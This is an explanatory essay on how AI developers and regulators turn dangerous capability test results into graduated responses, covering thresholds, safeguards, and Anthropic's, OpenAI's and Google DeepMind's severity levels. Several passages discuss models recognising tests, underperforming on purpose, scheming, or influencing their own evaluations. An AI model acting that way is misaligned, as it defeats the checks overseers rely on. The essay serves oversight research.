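# Graduated responses to dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

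## What dangerous capability tests are and why their results need a response plan

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests while they train a model, before they release it and sometimes afterwards. Government institutes and independent groups also run them. A graduated response framework is a plan for acting on the results. It sorts findings by severity, assigns an action to each level, and specifies in advance who will decide if the evidence is unclear.

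*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists the three dangers that company policies most often cover: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes what it would involve. Testers would give determined people with no relevant training some money, basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many in each group produced and released a weapon. In practice, testers use approximations. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or record where novices ask a human expert for help and put the same questions to a model. Most often,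 at least in 2024, they just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on those questions would be a poor substitute for an expert adviser, but a good score shows much less, because answering questions is easier than guiding a real project. METR reports that when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it used automated tasks, a public set of biology questions, and trials of how much the model helped novices.

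Cybersecurity tests can be more realistic, because an attack on a mock network harms nobody. On one simulated company network, a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles the scores of successive models on it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, averaged 22. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six.

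For AI research, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary company, proposes testing whether an AI system can complete, at least half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take a human expert eight hours or more. Such a system could cause harm indirectly by speeding up the development of more capable models, which could bring the other dangers before anyone can put oversight in place.

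All these scores depend on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do through prompting, tools and extra training. Anterola and colleagues note that on the 32-step network, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The GPT-4o score comes from the smaller budget, so part of the apparent progress since 2024 is due to testing with a larger one.

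### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model completes the network attack six times in ten. The company cannot tell from that number how serious the result is, whether to add protections or cancel the release, or who should decide.

Companies have built most of their response around capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or other action become necessary. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Some safeguards govern use, such as having the model refuse dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, or giving access only to vetted customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals, as the Carnegie Endowment piece points out. A developer's safety framework is the document that links thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Examples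 are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

When a company's policy has no threshold for a capability, a test result has no agreed consequence. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold in April 2026, and the company classed GPT-5.5 as having reached it, added safeguards and opened a restricted access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored higher on the same network, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold, so, as Anterola and colleagues observe, the result triggered no action under it. Anthropic could still act, but outsiders could not tell from the policy beforehand what the company would do.

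A complete graduated framework has four parts:

- a finding, which is what the testers conclude and how sure they are of it;
- a severity level, which is the finding's place on an ordered scale of seriousness;
- a response, which is the action that goes with that level, anywhere from further testing to halting development;
- a decision-maker, for cases in which the finding does not fit a level cleanly.

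Who decides on the response matters because unclear test results are common, including for some of the most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule of the form "if the model crosses the threshold, do this" doesn't settle what to do when nobody can tell whether it has, so someone has to choose. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what level and type of safeguards to require, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was less specific. Under it, the company would draw up a response plan from the results once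 a model passed the warning tests.

A red line is a single boundary that no one may cross, though people sometimes use the term for a whole framework of graduated responses. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) lists five red lines that the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. More than 300 prominent figures have since urged governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, in a call cited in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A graduated framework can have a red line at its top, but it also needs responses for the levels below, where a model may be worrying without being intolerable.

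An incident response plan begins after harm or a near miss, while a graduated framework responds to evidence of a dangerous capability, even if nobody has been hurt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company faced both situations at once in August 2026: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. Of the two, only the Astra evidence falls under a graduated framework.

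Finally, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A framework may require one as a response, as the first version of Google DeepMind's did for one of its stronger levels of deployment protection. But a safety case also depends on how severe the possible failure is, because a graver failure calls for a more rigorous argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case on scheming (a model covertly working against its developers) found no analysis of whether its rigour matched the stakes and had to do their own.

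### The if-then commitment and the first frameworks

The company frameworks are based on if-then commitments. If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer waits. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop this idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things such a policy should cover: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections fall behind, and how others can check that the developer keeps its commitments.

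Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the policy's most notable feature as a promise to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. A month later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) introduced the phrase "if-then" and urged companies to make detailed commitments of this kind while governments completed their regulations. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a scale running from low to critical. It could not release models that scored above medium after safeguards, or further develop models that scored above high. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024.

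That same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more have signed since, according to METR. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all.

Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can agree to them. People who think dangerous capabilities are near get safeguards soon. The Carnegie Endowment piece argues that those who expect them late or never are agreeing to little more than the cost of testing. The bargain is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that the tests work and that competitors make the same promise. METR saw the competition problem from the start and suggested an exception under which a developer might continue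 if others' recklessness left it no better option, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe.

Competition did undo the best-known promise, Anthropic's commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, arguing that a company that stops alone merely hands the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept much of that reasoning and prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow, but they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Both judgments seem right, since the policy now describes what the company will do more accurately but constrains it less.

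### What the company policies have in common

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, and METR compared them element by element.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
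| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

The policies agree most on safeguards and less on the steps that connect a test to a safeguard. Five don't state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities, so a reassuring result under them may reflect a weak test. Three have no capability thresholds. All the policies are counted as including accountability, but METR counts a policy if it states an intention to set up internal or external oversight of the policy, even if it doesn't name who rules on an ambiguous finding. The table records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Anthropic's entries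 in the two rows on halting are based on the version of its policy from before February 2026.

### What the law now requires

Legislators have begun to make these voluntary documents mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks.

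The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out duties under the EU's AI Act, comes closest to calling for a graduated scale. According to the text that METR reproduces, companies that sign the Code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached. California's law provides only that thresholds "may include" several tiers. The Code leaves the tier definitions and matching safeguards to the developer, so METR had to supply its own when it drafted an example framework around the Code.

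This gives companies considerable discretion. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal duty by loosening that framework. California requires a published justification within thirty days of a material change, and the EU Code requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office, but neither requires the company to list what it changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the stricter of two counting rules, the company's own account did not identify 64 percent of the material changes. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

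## How much a test result proves

The commitments in a safety framework take effect only once testers have reached a finding about a capability threshold. Three findings are possible:

- threshold crossed: the evidence shows that the model has the capability;
- threshold ruled out: the evidence shows, with enough confidence to act on, that the model lacks it;
- cannot rule out: the evidence does neither.

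Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two virology tests with three possible results. A score below 50 percent counts as ruling out that the model has crossed the capability threshold, a score above 80 percent counts as a sign that it has, and a score in between calls for further testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent on one test and 90 percent on the other. Falling just short of the upper cutoff on the first test made little difference, because Anthropic already had the corresponding safeguards in place.

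Most tests can rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. These rule-out tests measure something easier than the real danger, such as knowledge that any weapon-maker would need, so a model that fails almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but a model that passes may lack it too. Anthropic says that a pass on one of its own biology tests removes one reason for reassurance but isn't a sign of harm. As models improve, they pass more rule-out tests, and evaluators more often conclude that they cannot rule out the capability.

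### What a clean result is worth

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the capability was before the test, how often the test detects it when it is there, and how often the test gives a false alarm. Suppose the prior chance is 10 percent, and the test detects the capability in 80 percent of the models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the models that lack it.

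Picture a thousand such models. A hundred have the capability, and the test catches 80 of them. Nine hundred lack it, and 90 of those set off a false alarm. So 170 models test positive, and 80 of them, or 47 percent, really have the capability. The other 830 come out clean, but 20 of them have it too, which is about 2.4 percent. If p is the prior chance, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a model with a clean result has the capability after all is

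p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If weak elicitation cuts detection to 50 percent, 50 capable models will be among the 860 clean results, so a model with a clean result still has a 5.8 percent chance of being capable. The good test cut the risk to about a quarter of what it was, while the weak test cut it by less than half. The two clean results look identical, so a reader who doesn't know how hard the testers tried cannot tell whether the remaining chance is one in forty or one in seventeen.

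The same formula applies when a test is so easy that most harmless models pass it, and when a generation of models is so capable that a 50% chance of any one being dangerous is a reasonable starting guess.

| Situation | Prior | Detection | False alarms | Chance after a positive | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Weak elicitation | 10% | 50% | 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
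| Test too easy | 10% | 95% | 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
| More capable generation | 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

A positive result on the easy test barely changes the estimated probability that a model has the dangerous capability. For the more capable generation, a negative result still leaves an 18 percent chance that the model has it, so a test good enough to clear one model may not be good enough to clear its successor.

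These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows the detection rate of a real test, because measuring it would take a stock of models already known to have the capability. Running more tests also helps less than it seems to, because if the first test missed the capability due to poor prompting, the second probably did too. Two clean results would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 10 percent to about half a percent if the tests were independent and each had an 80 percent detection rate.

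### Why testers so often cannot rule a threshold out

By early 2026 the leading models had become too capable for many of their tests to measure further progress. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber capability. Opus 4.6 was also the company's first model to pass the rule-out mark on all six tasks in a computational biology set. By August the same problem affected the assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system. In that month's risk report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic expressed less confidence than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains.

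Harder questions don't solve this on their own, because someone has to decide which score would indicate danger. On one set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, while biology PhDs had scored 14 percent on a subset. Anthropic treats the test as a weak signal because it doesn't know what the passing score should be. In another trial, PhD-level experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had planned to treat fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning, but later lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes it easier to rule out a dangerous capability. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change made no difference to that model. The average fell from 8.4 errors with Opus 4 in two days to 6.6 with Opus 4.6 in three days and 5.6 with Opus 4.5 in four days, so the extra time could explain the whole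 improvement.

A high score can also overstate what a model can do. Test questions and answers circulate online, and a model trained on them may recall an answer instead of working it out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, whose training included data from two standard mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic tries to remove such material but acknowledges that the process is imprecise. Such leaks raise the false alarm rate, so they mainly weaken the evidence from positive results.

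Public tests barely cover some capabilities. Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Their study did not cover coding benchmarks or the specialised tests that companies run for themselves, so the gap they found is in general-purpose question sets. Even a perfect score on those sets would give no evidence of whether people could lose control of a model.

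Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak, whereas leaked answers have the opposite effect. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of low-level machine learning code, using two different scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the model achieved at best a 190-fold speedup, just short of the level that Anthropic estimates would take a human expert eight hours. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, well past the level for forty hours. In 2024 Anthropic had admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

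A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, or perform below its ability. Extra effort by the testers can fix poor prompting but may not fix this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. In its August risk report, the company argued that test recognition only partly undermines its checks for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says recognition could undermine the checks considerably, and much more so if the model really is dangerously misaligned. If he is right, the checks are least reliable for the most dangerous models, and an average detection rate overstates how well they catch those models. He expects that deliberate underperformance would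 probably be discovered over time, but is less sure about underperformance from a lack of motivation, which he thinks already exists to some extent.

Testers also depend on the models they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own results this way, though it found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals.

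### Early warnings and safety buffers

A developer can allow for missed capabilities by acting before a model reaches the threshold. In an early-warning test, the trigger sits below the threshold, at a point from which the model might cross it before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind (2025) says it builds its wider risk assessments around such tests, and calls the trigger an alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents.

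The safety buffer is the distance between the trigger and the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, a test was supposed to trigger while the model was still a factor of six short of the threshold in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The company also had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If the estimates were right, no model could cross the threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

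The buffer also protected against bad elicitation. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the old rule for a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. Under that rule, Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks, but it expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary.

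Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer in October 2024. The company had reviewed the policy's first year and found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. It concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. In the revised policy, Anthropic asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results. It also replaced tests specified in advance with an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger too early.

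Dropping a number that nobody could measure was reasonable, but "far enough" leaves more to the judgment of whoever makes the case. In 2024 Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is much less convincing now, because Anthropic refers to a capability jump between Opus 4.6 and its next major model, Mythos Preview, in a passage of its August 2026 risk report that Mowshowitz quotes.

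### From biology scores to help in the laboratory

Setting a trigger early means accepting more false alarms. How many depends on the gap between a model's good test score and the real help it gives people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for novices in a physical laboratory.

The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory, a harmless virus as the target, and a list of objectives, but no instructions on how to reach them. The AI group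 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Both groups had four hours of training in using AI models, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

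This is much less help than written tests would suggest. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Novices also gain from models when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may lack the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A biology benchmark is therefore best used to rule out a dangerous capability.

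The trial is weak evidence that models give no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for core success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. For a doubling, that is a worse chance of detection than the weakly elicited test had in the example above. The result is evidence against very large effects but provides little evidence about modest ones.

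The tasks were also easier than a real project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. But better-trained users might have got more from the models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. The most important limits are that the models date from mid-2025 and that the users were novices. Newer models may help more, and any model may help experts more. When Anthropic gave 20 molecular biology PhDs a design exercise, those with a model scored about twice as high as those without one, although the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

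### The judgment on Claude Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's AI research tests for them to rule out that it had crossed the company's threshold, and Anthropic had no comparable trial to rely on instead. A model would cross the threshold, which the company has since reworded, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks similar to the company's own work, and a score below 0.60 would have ruled this out.

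Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, given three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. It reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic also had some other evidence, including ordinary research tasks that the model failed and an entry-level human would have found straightforward.

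Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but described itself as in a "gray zone" and said the case for this conclusion was more tenuous than for any previous model. In a statement on 10 February 2026, it said that confidently ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on these assessments alone, it published a report on sabotage risk, written to the standard required if the model had crossed the threshold. The report rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

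METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest answer offered in Anthropic's staff survey was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance, so estimates of 1 percent and 45 percent would have produced the same answer. The survey's wording may also have nudged staff towards lower estimates. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk, and one of them never gave a direct answer about the threshold. METR based its own conclusion largely on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research.

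A finding of "cannot rule out" would have been more accurate, given the evidence Anthropic cited. Anthropic's actions matched that finding more closely than its formal decision did, because the company met both requirements its policy sets for crossing the threshold. The sabotage report provided the required case on misalignment risk, and the model already had the required level of security.

### Whether to treat "cannot rule out" as a crossing

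The case for doing so as a general rule has four premises:

1. If a model has the capability and the developer applies no safeguards, the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible.
2. If the model lacks the capability and the developer applies safeguards anyway, the cost is smaller, and the developer can lift them later.
3. Testing often cannot settle which is true before the developer has to act.
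4. The developer controls the quality of the tests. If only a proven crossing triggers safeguards, a company with poor tests gets away with doing less than a company with good ones.

It follows that safeguards should apply until the developer has ruled out that the model has reached the threshold. The first premise is hard to dispute for thresholds that companies define by catastrophic harm, and the experience with Opus 4.6 supports the third. The fourth puts the burden of proof on the party best able to produce the evidence. The second is the most open to challenge, because safeguards differ so much in cost. A filter on certain virology questions is fairly cheap and easy to remove, but holding back a model for months is expensive, and the developer cannot recover the lost time.

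Google DeepMind has written this kind of uncertainty into a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, discusses a level for models with which the undermining of human control "cannot be ruled out". It criticises the definition as vague and notes that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. A developer that treats uncertainty as crossing a threshold still has to decide how much uncertainty counts, since nobody can reduce the risk to human control to zero.

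Critics can object that the rule would put safeguards on many harmless models. In the worked example, 53 percent of the models that test positive lack the capability, and the share could be higher among models with an ambiguous result. Much of the burden would fall on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses and security staff who cannot use it to find flaws in their own systems. Once new models routinely do too well on every test to rule the capability out, the rule would cover nearly all of them, and failing to rule it out would no longer help anyone decide which models deserve the most attention.

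The response to an uncertain result can be provisional. The developer applies safeguards at once, says what evidence would justify lifting them, and sets a date to review the decision. Further testing can then quickly confirm that the model has crossed the capability threshold or clear it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a crossing by its Astra model, and *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the crossing less than four weeks later.

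That answers the objection only if a better test is available. If every available test is too easy, no new result will justify lifting the safeguards, and a provisional measure becomes permanent. The reply also works only while the developer controls the model, which it no longer does once it has published the weights. The case for the rule is therefore strongest for safeguards that cause little disruption and are easy to remove. Before a more disruptive step such as halting development, a developer also needs to weigh how likely the model is to have the capability, and how much harm would come from acting needlessly or from failing to act.

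## How severity levels are defined

Anyone acting on a finding must first rate its severity. Some scales rank models by capability, others by residual risk, which is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place, and others by the harm a model has already caused. The same model can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another.

OpenAI's capability scale would class a model as "High" if it could coach a science student through making a known biological weapon. The table shows four events involving one such hypothetical model. The rating in the last cell comes from a 2026 expert survey discussed below.

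| Event | Capability | Residual risk | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal the ability before release | High | Low, while only a few staff have access | None |
| The company releases the model behind strong filters | High | Low, if the filters hold | None |
| Someone steals the weights and removes the filters | High | Very high | None |
| A group uses the stolen copy and injures three people | High | Very high | Substantial |

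The capability level is the same in every row, so it can't show whether the safeguards are working. The harm column can't show this in time, because it stays empty until it is too late to prevent the injuries.

Google DeepMind's framework explicitly distinguishes "inherent risk", meaning what a model could do without protections, from residual risk, which the company assesses second. When assessing residual risk from misuse, the company can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people attempt such misuse, and whether rival models offer the same capability with weaker protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise covers capability levels and misuse safeguards in separate chapters.

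Nearly all the levels that companies have published describe capability. Residual risk has no comparable set of levels. Google DeepMind judges it either acceptable or not, and OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it.

### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and Critical if it could make such harm possible in a fundamentally new way. The framework applies both levels to three areas.

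| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to tools and equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
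| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention, or devises and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
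| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI's 2023 scale also had low and medium levels. The company dropped them in 2025 and kept the other two, which it said correspond to specific commitments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of the framework because it no longer fitted the systems being built. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing definition to class Astra as Critical.

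Google DeepMind calls its main levels Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities a model would need. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, defines five:

- **CBRN uplift** (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons): the model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.
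- **Cyber uplift:** the model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes settings, with additional severe harm as a reasonable expectation. The company calls this level exploratory.
- **Machine learning research acceleration:** people have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate.
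- **Machine learning research automation:** the model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. One level covers the same weapons as CBRN uplift, but at a smaller scale of harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and its definition includes the phrase "cannot rule out".

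The research acceleration level is unusual because a model reaches it only after AI progress has sped up. This avoids arguments over whether a test score predicts real acceleration, but it means the level gives no warning. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a similar measure, which OpenAI calls a "lagging indicator", alongside a leading indicator, the superhuman research agent. Either is enough for a model to reach the Critical level.

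### Why Anthropic stopped fixing future levels in advance

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In the company's 2023 policy they ranked models:

- **ASL-1:** systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.
- **ASL-2:** systems that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable to be useful, or offer little that a search engine doesn't.
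- **ASL-3:** systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomous abilities.
- **ASL-4 and above:** not yet defined.

Each of Anthropic's levels came with a list of required controls, and the company promised to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below.

Anthropic moved away from this scheme in stages, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 the company redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards instead of a class of model, so that it could match protections to a specific capability. The first policy had treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have some threshold in place while Anthropic studied the threat. In the same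 revision, Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had described did not need ASL-3 protection. In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the next level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to a biological threshold and far from an autonomy threshold, and a single number would not show the difference.

Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current protections, but for future capabilities it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid", according to Appendix B of version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. A list written years earlier could require controls that attackers had since learned to defeat. Anthropic now specifies the argument a developer should be able to make and the attackers that argument must cover. For models that could help with new biological weapons, for example, a developer should make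 a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, depending on how capable the likely attackers are.

The policy now has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
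- **New chemical and biological weapons:** with the model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and the result could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** people rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
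- **Automated research:** AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security.

The misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, so a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access.

For automated research, Anthropic currently tests only for the automation of AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons plausibly related to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again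 in July, and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply. Under the July wording, AI that only offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count, even if progress would be far slower without it.

Dropping the lists of defences was sensible, because people knew little in 2023 about which ones would work. But outsiders can check a list item by item, while only competent reviewers can judge an argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment.

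### From test scores to a capability level

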